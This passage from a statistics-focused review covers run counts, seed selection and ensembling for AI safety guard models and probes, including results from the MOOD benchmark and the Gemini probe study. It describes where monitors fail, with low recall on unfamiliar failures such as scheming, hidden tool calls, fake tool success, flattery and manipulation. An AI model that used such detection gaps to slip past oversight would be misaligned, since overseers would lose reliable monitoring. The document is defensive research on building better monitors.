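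A claim that two recipes perform equally well needs an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and accepts the claim only if the confidence interval for the difference (usually 90% for this test) lies entirely within that margin. With σ = 3.3, 80% power takes slightly more than 20 runs per recipe, even if the recipes are identical. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) tests such designs on two public collections, one of 1,000 runs of a small network and one based on 25 pretrained versions of BERT. The BERT collection has five fine-tuning runs for each version, 125 in all, but the paper uses only one per version. Runs that share a pretrained model are not independent when a claim also covers pretraining.

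Having only a few runs also weakens a comparison with a released checkpoint. ProtectAI's newer classifier is 18.1 points ahead of the average of Akhi's three runs. If we treat it as one run of a recipe with the same seed standard deviation (3.3 points), then t = 18.1 / (3.3 × √(1 + 1/3)) = 4.7. Three runs leave only two degrees of freedom, so t must exceed 4.3 to be significant at the 5% level. The lead is therefore only just significant as evidence of a difference between the recipes (p is about 0.04).

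### Pairing runs and choosing a test

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend pairing. The first run of each recipe uses the same seed and data split, as does the second run of each, and so on, and the test uses the differences within pairs. If paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the number of pairs needed is

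n ≈ 15.7 (1 − ρ) σ² / Δ².

(Their appendix gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. It should be √(σ_A² + σ_B²), so pairing saves less than the appendix implies.)

Pairing helps when the shared factor affects both recipes in the same way, as an unusually difficult data split would, but a shared seed may not do this. The correlation of −0.36 between Alderete and colleagues' two training methods would make pairing slightly harmful. Pairing also halves the degrees of freedom. With three pairs, the threshold for t is 4.3 instead of 2.8, so pairing helps only if the correlation is above roughly 0.6. With five pairs, the correlation must exceed about 0.3. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing when in doubt, which is sound for 20 or 30 runs but risky for three.

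Researchers who doubt that scores are normally distributed often use tests that do not assume it, but these tests also have problems in small samples. The Mann-Whitney test, for example, uses only the order of the scores. Three runs of recipe A and three of recipe B can be ordered in 20 ways, so even if every run of A beats every run of B, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10. The test cannot reach the 5% level with three runs each, and its power was zero in the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues. With four runs each, the lowest possible p-value is 0.03.

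The bootstrap has the opposite problem when researchers resample runs instead of prompts. Three or five scores rarely cover the full range of possible results, so the intervals are too narrow. In the 2018 study by Colas and colleagues, the bootstrap produced false differences about 10% of the time in small samples, twice the intended rate. They advised against using it with fewer than 20 runs, and in 2019 they raised the minimum to 50.

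Both studies recommend Welch's t-test with a significance level below 5%, because its false positive rate can also exceed the nominal one. In the 2018 study's example with five seeds per algorithm, Welch's test gave p = 0.031 and the bootstrap interval excluded zero, even though the two "algorithms" were the same code. Similarly, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one configuration into two groups of five, which appeared to come from different distributions.

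### When runs fall into clusters

The misranking formula assumes that scores are spread around one central value, but some recipes produce mostly good runs and a few bad ones. Suppose recipe A scores 85% in nine runs out of ten and 55% in the tenth, while recipe B always scores 83%. A's mean is 82%, so B is better on average by one point. A's standard deviation is 9 points, so the formula gives a 46% chance that a single-run comparison ranks the recipes wrongly, but the actual chance is 90% because A outscores B in nine runs out of ten.

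A few runs will often miss A's bad runs. Three runs of A include no bad run 73% of the time, which makes A look both better than B and perfectly stable. A 95% chance of seeing at least one bad run requires 29 runs. If the bad runs also do badly on familiar data, the developer can discard them, and A becomes the better choice. McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERT runs, whose performance differed only on unfamiliar sentences, suggest that familiar data will not always reveal the bad runs.

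Clusters of equal size cause fewer problems for a t-test than unequal ones. In the 2019 simulations by Colas and colleagues, a t-test with five runs per recipe had a 79% chance of detecting a difference of two standard deviations, whether the scores followed a normal distribution or an even mixture of two normal distributions. When the clusters are unequal, it is better to report the share of bad runs separately from the average of the good ones. Distinguishing a 10% share of bad runs from a 30% share with 80% power still takes about 62 runs per recipe.

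### Several test sets

Guard models are usually tested on several unfamiliar datasets, and the number of runs needed depends on whether the claim is about the average score across them or the score on each one. For the average, σ is the standard deviation of a run's average score, which is often smaller than the standard deviation on a single dataset. For Stacey and colleagues' middle-layer probe, averaging over three sets of questions reduced the standard deviation from 10 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting a 5-point difference would therefore take about 17 runs instead of 64.

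Testing each dataset separately raises the chance of a false positive. If there is no real difference on any of five datasets, five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 1%. This raises the constant in the sample-size formula from 15.7 to 23.4, so each recipe needs about 50% more runs.

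A third approach is to treat each dataset as one observation and test whether A usually beats B. The usual test, Wilcoxon's signed-rank test, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.06 with five datasets. Bouthillier and colleagues note that machine-learning papers often use only three to five datasets. With so few, they consider it more practical to accept a method only if it improves on every dataset, with a correction for multiple tests.

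### Published recommendations

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging two recipes by P(A > B), the probability that a run of A beats a run of B. If A is the better recipe, comparing single runs ranks the two wrongly with probability 1 − P(A > B). They call a result meaningful if P(A > B) could plausibly be at least 0.75. For normally distributed scores, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to a difference in mean score of 0.95σ. The result must also be significant, with the confidence interval for P(A > B) entirely above 0.5. Detecting a probability of 0.75 takes 29 runs per recipe.

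They compared the P(A > B) rule with common practice in simulations based on five tasks, including image classification and two language tasks with BERT. One common practice is to pick a winner if a single run leads by about 2σ, the size of a typical published improvement. This gave false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the meaningful differences. Averaging 50 runs with the same 2σ threshold reduced false positives to under 5% but raised misses to about 90%, because the threshold wasn't adjusted for the number of runs. With 50 runs, the P(A > B) rule had about 5% false positives and 30% misses.

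| Study | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Reimers and Gurevych | Compare the distributions of scores over many runs, not single scores |
| Colas and colleagues (2018) | Run a pilot of at least 20 runs, then more runs than the power calculation prescribes |
| Colas and colleagues (2019) | Use about 100 runs per recipe for a difference of 0.5σ, 20 for σ, and 5 to 10 for 2σ |
| Card and colleagues | Calculate power before the evaluation, and release checkpoints or validation predictions so that others can do so |
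| Bouthillier and colleagues | Vary as many sources of chance as possible, and use 29 runs to detect P(A > B) = 0.75 |

Colas and colleagues call for 20 runs and Bouthillier and colleagues for 29 to detect almost the same difference. Bouthillier and colleagues need more because they accept only a 5% chance of missing it, rather than 20%. The figure of 100 runs for a difference of 0.5σ is cautious, since the formula gives 64, including the extra run for the t-test.

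The advice to vary more than the seed matters for claims about a method in general. If a researcher tunes the hyperparameters once and then trains k times, all the runs share whatever luck the tuning had. With v as the variance of one run's score and ρ as the correlation that the shared choices create, the variance of the average is

v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k,

which approaches ρv and not zero as k grows. In the experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in their initial weights was at best as precise as averaging two runs that repeated everything, including the tuning. Varying the data split, data order and dropout as well was much better, at times equivalent to 100 complete repetitions. It also took 21 hours of computing instead of 1,070.

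### Adding seed variance to claims of superiority

Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated how seed variance affects published claims in medical imaging. They built on work by Christodoulou and colleagues, who had estimated the probability that the method with the higher score is actually no better. That probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers they examined and 53% of the papers on segmentation (outlining organs or tumours), even though the estimate covered only the uncertainty from a finite test set. For segmentation, Sanchez and colleagues added a seed variance δ² for each method:

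SE² = SE²_test + δ_A² + δ_B²

They set δ to 1 percentage point, near the middle of the 0.2 to 2.4 range they found in studies of repeated training. With this spread, a method had to lead by more than about 3 points for the probability of a false claim to fall below 5%. A lead of about 1 point was unreliable however large the test set, because the seed terms in the misranking formula remain even when the test set is unlimited. With only those terms left, a 1-point lead has a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction, and the lead has to reach 2.3 points before that chance falls to 5%. A finite test set increases the lead required.

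With the 3.3 points measured for Akhi's full-size model, the minimum lead would be 7.7 points. Averaging n runs per method divides each δ² by n, so ten runs per method would reduce the minimum lead to 2.4 points.

Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that the value of δ may be too high for large test sets. It comes from studies with at most 188 test cases, where flipped verdicts add more to the spread. Their correction also applies only to claims about methods, not to a choice between two finished models.

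### Replicating large guards

Most research groups can afford twenty fine-tuning runs of an encoder or a probe, but they may not be able to afford as many for a guard with tens of billions of weights. One compromise is to replicate the cheaper models more often. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) used three to five seeds per size for many of its models with up to 64 million weights, and one to three for those with 163 or 431 million. Some of its experiments on models with seven billion weights used three seeds, and others used only one. It counts each training run as one observation, however many checkpoints it saved from that run. The weakness of replicating small models more often is that they may not have the same σ as large ones. Akhi's results raise this possibility but do not settle it.

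Another option is to replicate one recipe at full size and judge single runs of other recipes against the spread of its results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* did this with a model of 35 billion weights fine-tuned to reason in Greek. Accuracy across three runs of one recipe had a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, which was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe in the study. The 95% interval for that standard deviation was 2.3 to 27.7 points. However, all three models reasoned entirely in Greek, and the average length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A single run may therefore be enough for some measures but far too little for others.

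The cost of having so few replicates is a high threshold. If one recipe has m runs with standard deviation s, and another recipe has the same σ but only one run, the single run differs significantly from the mean of the others if the gap exceeds

t · s · √(1 + 1/m),

where t is the 5% threshold for m − 1 degrees of freedom. This comes to 5.0s with three replicates, 3.0s with five and 2.4s with ten. At 4.4 points, three replicates could confirm only a gap of 22 points or more.

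Pooling estimates from similar recipes lowers the threshold without further training. Akhi's runs with 25%, 50% and 100% of the training data had standard deviations of 2.1, 2.3 and 3.3 points. If the true value is the same for all three, the pooled estimate is

√((2.1² + 2.3² + 3.3²)/3) = 2.6 points,

with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.8. The three runs on the full training set alone give an interval of 1.7 to 21.

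Researchers can also borrow σ from other papers, as Sanchez and colleagues did, but only from experiments that use the same measure, the same kind of model, and a similar gap between training and test data. The standard deviations that studies of safety classifiers report on unfamiliar inputs range from 0.15 to 10.9 points, which changes the number of runs needed by a factor of about 5,000. If no closely matched estimate exists and a developer can do only one run, the result is still valid evidence about that checkpoint.

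Adding runs one at a time until a difference becomes significant is not a valid way to use fewer runs. Card and colleagues point out that this procedure can always produce a significant result eventually, so researchers should fix the number of runs in advance or use a test designed for repeated checks.

### A reporting checklist

| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is about checkpoints or recipes | Only a claim about recipes needs replicates |
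| The number of runs per recipe, and when the researchers chose it | Stopping at a favourable moment produces false positives |
| What changed between runs (initial weights, data order, training examples, tuning) | The spread covers only the sources of chance that varied |
| Every run's score on every test set | A mean and standard deviation can hide clusters |
| Any discarded runs, and the rule for discarding them | Removing bad runs changes both the mean and the spread |
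| The difference between recipes with its confidence interval, the test, and whether runs were paired | Readers can see which differences the data still allow |
| The smallest difference the study could detect with 80% power | An inconclusive result may only mean that there were too few runs |
| The number of comparisons and any correction | Testing many datasets or recipes makes a chance finding likely |
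| For recipes with one run, the source of the estimate of σ | A borrowed value may not fit the model or the type of attack |
| The seed of any released checkpoint, and how the developer chose it | A checkpoint chosen for its score is not a typical run |

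## Choosing, averaging and combining runs

A developer who has trained a guard model under several seeds usually has to ship one classifier. The simplest option is to keep the run that does best on validation data. The developer can also combine the runs by pooling their scores or averaging their weights. Stable fine-tuning settings help in either case because they prevent most failed runs.

### Choosing the best of 100 seeds

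Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs for Gemini with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This loss is a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The test data covered nine kinds of input, including multi-turn conversations, jailbreaks and prompts of about a million tokens, but the validation data covered only short ordinary prompts and short attacks.

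Compared with the seed whose validation loss was the median, the chosen seed reduced test loss by 0.008 on average across designs. The median reduction was only 0.003, so a few designs must account for much of the average. Changing the design could have a larger effect. With median seeds, the loss was 0.064 for a simple linear probe and 0.025 for the best design, a difference 13 times the median gain from choosing a seed. But replacing an existing type of probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, with the design that Kramár and colleagues selected only reduced the loss from 0.035 to 0.026, about the same as the average gain from choosing a seed. They advise developers to prioritize better designs over an extensive search for seeds, but still to try several seeds.

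The seed with the lowest test loss was often much better than the chosen seed. Part of that gap is luck, because the lowest of 100 noisy test losses would look good even if all the seeds were equally good. Kramár and colleagues suggest a better mix of validation data might close some of the gap, which is plausible because the validation data cover two of the nine kinds of input.

Lucky seeds can also distort a search over designs. Kramár and colleagues generated about 2,500 probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. They believe a large early improvement came from lucky seeds. The final designs gained less on test data than they had during the search. Running several seeds for each design reduced the problem.

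### Why a best seed needs a fair opponent

If a developer trains k runs, picks the one with the highest test score and compares it with a single run of a rival recipe, the developer's run will probably score higher even if the recipes are identical. The table shows how far the best run lies above the average, measured in standard deviations across seeds, and how often it beats the rival's single run, assuming normally distributed scores.

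| Runs to choose from | Average lead | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% |

If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, as they did for Akhi's full-size model, the best of ten runs would be about 5 points above the recipe's average. Choosing the run on validation data shrinks this gap but does not remove it. For a fair comparison, both recipes need the same number of runs and the same selection rule.

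Kramár and colleagues used a bootstrap to compare designs. They resampled the 100 seeds of each design, took the seed with the lowest validation loss in each resample, and recorded its test loss. They then calculated how often one design's chosen seed beat another's. Their selected design beat both linear baselines every time and the existing attention probe more than 99.6% of the time. It beat the two other leading designs 51% and 48% of the time, so the data do not show which of the three is best.

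The paper describes all three leading designs as significantly better than every baseline, but one of them beat the attention probe in only about 91% of resamples, short of the usual 95%. Each design's result also reflects the test losses of only about three runs, even though each resample draws 100 seeds. Because the seeds are drawn with replacement, a resample has a 63% chance of including the seed with the lowest validation loss, which is then selected. One of the three best seeds is selected 95% of the time.

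### When a good seed stays good

Choosing a seed works only if its validation score predicts its score on other data. If r is the correlation between the two scores across seeds, σ the seed standard deviation on the new data and m the average lead from the table above, the expected gain is

gain = r · m · σ.

The chosen run keeps its whole lead when r = 1 and is no better on average than a randomly chosen run when r = 0.

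The comparison of two halves of a test set showed that r can be close to zero for well-trained image classifiers. An early version of that study, *Calibrated Chaos* (Jordan, 2023), reaches the same conclusion for BERT-base and attributes the improvement from reporting the best of several runs entirely to overfitting to the validation set.

Some other properties of a classifier carry over much better. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, studied certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no small change alters the classifier's label. In symbols, the program must prove that

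‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x),

where x is the original image, f(x) its label, and ε the largest change allowed in any pixel. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in images of Mars. Accuracy hardly varied, because they stopped each run when it reached a set level. Certified robustness varied enormously. For one value of ε, it averaged 54.3% on the digits with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

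Le and Cao then split their 100 test images in half and correlated the networks' results between the halves. They contrast these correlations with the 3.1% figure they cite from Jordan's work on accuracy. The last column gives the result of the gain formula for the best of ten runs.

| Measure | Correlation between halves | Expected gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of image classifiers | 3.1% | 0.05 |
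| Certified robustness, digits | 96.6–98.9% | 1.5 |
| Certified robustness, Mars | 31.1–83.4% | 0.5–1.3 |

The correlations differ because the balance between lasting differences and flipped verdicts differs. If L is the variance of the lasting differences between seeds and F the variance that flips add on one half of the test set, then

r = L / (L + F).

Jordan's estimates of these variances give r ≈ 2.5%, close to the cited 3.1%. For certified robustness on the digits, L is so large that r would be about 94% even if flips contributed as much as possible. For the Mars images, the same calculation gives at least 19% at the value of ε with the lowest correlation. That correlation is therefore low partly because each half has only 50 images, and a larger test set would identify the better seeds more reliably. With ten networks, the 95% interval for the lowest Mars correlation is about −40%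 to 79%, so the differences between values of ε may be due to chance.

Le and Cao object to choosing the most robust seed because doing so treats the seed as a setting to tune after the tests. This objection is sound for a claim about a training method but weaker for a developer who ships the chosen checkpoint, because a proof about that checkpoint remains true however the developer found it. But the checkpoint's overall score on the data used to choose it overstates its performance, so the developer needs fresh data to estimate that performance.

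In both studies, the two halves came from the same source. But a guard model's developer wants a seed that will handle unfamiliar attacks, and performance on familiar data is a poor predictor of that. In Jordan's ImageNet experiment, accuracy on the ordinary validation photos explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on each shifted test set. The correlation was therefore below 0.1, so using those photos to choose the best of 100 seeds would raise accuracy on a shifted set by at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The two shifted sets with many sketch-like images had a correlation of about 0.37 with each other, so choosing the best seed on one would gain about 0.9 standard deviations on the other. A validation set of unfamiliar attacks can therefore help if they resemble the ones the guard model will receive.

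### Ways to combine runs

When no validation set can identify the best seed, a developer can use several runs together as an ensemble. The usual method averages the members' scores:

S(x) = [S₁(x) + … + S_k(x)] / k.

The ensemble flags a prompt if its members' average score exceeds a threshold. Another rule uses the highest score, max S_i(x), so one member scoring above the threshold is enough to flag a prompt. Both rules require running every member, so five large guards take about five times as much compute as one. Even 100 probes would take less than a hundredth as much compute as a second language model.

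Weight averaging avoids the extra cost. *Improving BERT Fine-Tuning via Self-Ensemble and Self-Distillation* (2020) distinguishes a "voted BERT", which adds up the probabilities from several fine-tuned models, from an "averaged BERT", a single model with the weights

θ = (θ₁ + … + θ_k) / k.

In a linear classifier, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the raw scores. In a deep network the two can differ, and the averaged weights can perform worse than either of two runs if a barrier of higher loss separates them. Juneja and colleagues found such barriers between BERT runs that had learned different rules. Before shipping averaged weights, a developer should at least check their loss on familiar data.

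A weak run can also make an average of scores worse. *Hate-Alert@DravidianLangTech-EACL2021* (2021), which describes an entry in a competition on offensive language, addresses this by weighting the runs unequally. The team trained two of its best models with ten seeds and set each run's weight with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines good solutions. Weights fitted to validation data, like a seed chosen on that data, may not suit unfamiliar inputs.

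### Less variation is not the same as better detection

Suppose each member's score on a prompt is the ideal score plus an error. Let σ² now be the variance of these errors across prompts, and ρ the correlation between the errors of two members. The error of the averaged score then has the variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ) / k].

The term ρσ² comes from mistakes that all the runs share, so adding members does not reduce it. The rest of the variance comes from the individual seeds and shrinks as members are added. With five members, averaging removes 40% of the error variance when ρ = 0.5 but only 8% when ρ = 0.9.

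Averaging still makes the result more predictable when ρ is high. If the developer trained five new runs and averaged them, the shared mistakes would stay the same and only the seed-specific errors would change. The standard deviation of a prompt's score across such five-run averages is 1/√5, or about 45%, of the standard deviation across single runs, whatever ρ is.

For the guard with two features, intent and wording, 9% of seeds failed when the wording feature was −0.5 times the intent feature. Averaging five runs reduces the chance of failure to about 0.1%, because most runs learned a usable rule and the average is close to the typical run. When the wording feature was the exact opposite of intent, at −1 times its value, half the seeds failed, and an average of five runs still fails half the time.

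Combining runs can reduce recall. Suppose each of five runs catches 80% of one type of attack and 20% of another, flags 5% of harmless prompts, and makes mistakes independently of the others.

| Rule for flagging | Attack type usually caught | Attack type usually missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| At least three of five runs | 94% | 6% | 0.1% |
| At least one of five runs | nearly 100% | 67% | 23% |

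Majority voting gives each prompt the label that most runs chose, even when that label is wrong. Averaging the scores has much the same effect when most scores are close to 0 or 1. Akhi's classifiers caught an average of 18.2% of encoded attacks, so a majority vote might well have caught fewer. With an unchanged threshold, the highest-score rule flags a prompt when any run does, which catches many of the missed attacks but multiplies false alarms. The developer then has to raise the threshold, which loses some of the added recall.

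### An ensemble that helped

In *Bagging BERT Models for Robust Aggression Identification*, Risch and Krestel (2020) combined runs to classify social media posts as not aggressive, covertly aggressive or overtly aggressive. They trained each model on a different random 90% of the training posts and used the other 10% to decide when to stop training, whereas bagging normally draws each model's training sample with replacement. They then added up the models' probabilities for each label and chose the label with the highest total.

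One paper fine-tuned BERT-base with 100 seeds and tested 1,000 random combinations of the resulting models for each ensemble size. Average F1 rose until the ensemble had 10 to 15 members, then levelled off. A single model scored about four points below the best ensemble, although the paper's conclusion puts the gain at about two. Ensembling helped more when only the head's initial weights varied than when only the data split varied. In a competition, the paper's ensembles of 15 to 25 models came first in five of six tasks.

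The ensembles raised the average score as well as reducing variation, but the conditions were favourable. Each language had only about 6,000 posts, and single models varied by up to five points, so a large part of their errors was probably specific to the seed. Risch and Krestel also note that the models in this experiment seemed undertrained. The test posts came from the official validation set, so the experiment shows what an ensemble gains on familiar data.

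### An ensemble that did not

Feng and colleagues tested ensembles on unfamiliar data with their benchmark, MOOD. Existing guard models are trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find an unfamiliar one to test them on. MOOD therefore restricts the training data. Developers may start from any pretrained model but can train it only on MOOD's 85,164 labelled conversations and a set of general instruction examples.

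Four of the seven unfamiliar kinds of failure involve unusual prompts: jailbreaks, pretending that a software call succeeded, hiding a call from the user, and writing insecure code. The other three are unusual responses to ordinary prompts: scheming, extreme flattery, and advice meant to control the user. Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that the training data lacked these failures. The model found most of them in under 1% of training conversations, and the researchers attribute most of the matches to the model's mistakes.

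Feng and colleagues combined five guards by taking the highest score, expecting the members to disagree on unfamiliar conversations. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model and a 1% limit on false positives, average recall was 38.8% for one guard and 37.1% for the ensemble. They explain that the members' outputs were so correlated that the ensemble behaved much like a single guard. Neither caught any insecure code. Compared with one guard, the ensemble lowered recall on scheming from 37.1% to 28.8% and raised it on jailbreaks from 46.3% to 48.4%.

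The ensemble was slightly better with Qwen2.5 7B, at 33.5% against 32.0%, and was ahead by 0.3 points with Gemma at a 0.5% limit, so the result does not show that ensembles make guards worse. The study used only the highest-score rule and did not test averaging, but averaging could not have corrected failures that every member scored as safe.

Ensemble members that share a pretrained model are likely to share mistakes. Sellam and colleagues compared fine-tuned BERT models on the HANS sentence pairs for which word overlap suggests the wrong answer. Two models gave the same label 88% of the time if they had the same pretraining seed and 82% of the time if they had different ones. Developers could therefore make members less correlated by building them from different pretrained models, although the difference in agreement is modest.

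### Combining different kinds of detector

MOOD's larger gains came from adding a detector of unfamiliar inputs to one guard. The combined score is

S = S_guard + λ · S_unfamiliar,

where Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. They tried three signals of unfamiliarity: the distance of a conversation's activations from those of safe training conversations, its perplexity (how poorly a model trained on safe conversations predicts the text), and a language model's own rating of its uncertainty. The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B. The first column of recall includes familiar unsafe conversations, and the last column gives the share of harmless Swahili conversations flagged.

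| Monitor | Average recall | Seven unfamiliar kinds only | False alarms in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| One guard | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five guards, highest score | 37.1% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and uncertainty rating | 41.2% | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and activation distance | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard, perplexity and activation distance | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

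Perplexity achieved about two thirds of the gain from activation distance, with a ninth as many false alarms in Swahili. But activation distance is a better choice for a developer who can collect harmless examples of each new kind of traffic, since a few such examples removed most of its false alarms in Swahili. Adding activation distance helped more when the limit on false positives for familiar inputs was looser. It raised average recall from 33.7% to 34.9% at a 0.5% limit, and from 44.1% to 56.3% at 2%.

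Adding these detectors can improve recall more than using a larger model. A Qwen2.5 guard with 1.5 billion weights, combined with perplexity and activation distance, had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard with 32 billion weights and no detector. But for the 27-billion-weight Gemma guard, the same combination added only 0.4 points.

Guards can also differ in their training data. Feng and colleagues trained extra guards on one of the seven kinds of failure each, then counted how many failures of a different kind at least one of them caught. For Gemma 2 9B, six such guards together caught an average of 47.0%. A single guard trained on all six other kinds caught 51.8%, even though the group had a looser limit on false alarms, since each member could raise its own. The single guard caught more failures than the group for four of six base models and fewer for the other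 two. A developer with several kinds of attack data therefore has no clear reason to divide them among the members of an ensemble.

The Gemini study found a benefit from combining a probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe classifies a prompt by itself when its score is very low or very high, and otherwise passes the prompt to the language model. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than either classifier alone, at about a fiftieth of the language model's cost. Kramár and colleagues caution that the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

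A cascade cannot correct a probe's confident mistakes, because it never sends those prompts to the language model. In the DeBERTa run that Shire and Kim examined most closely, 32.1% of the difficult harmless prompts scored at least 0.9. If that classifier were the first stage of a cascade with an upper threshold of 0.9, it would block that 32.1%.
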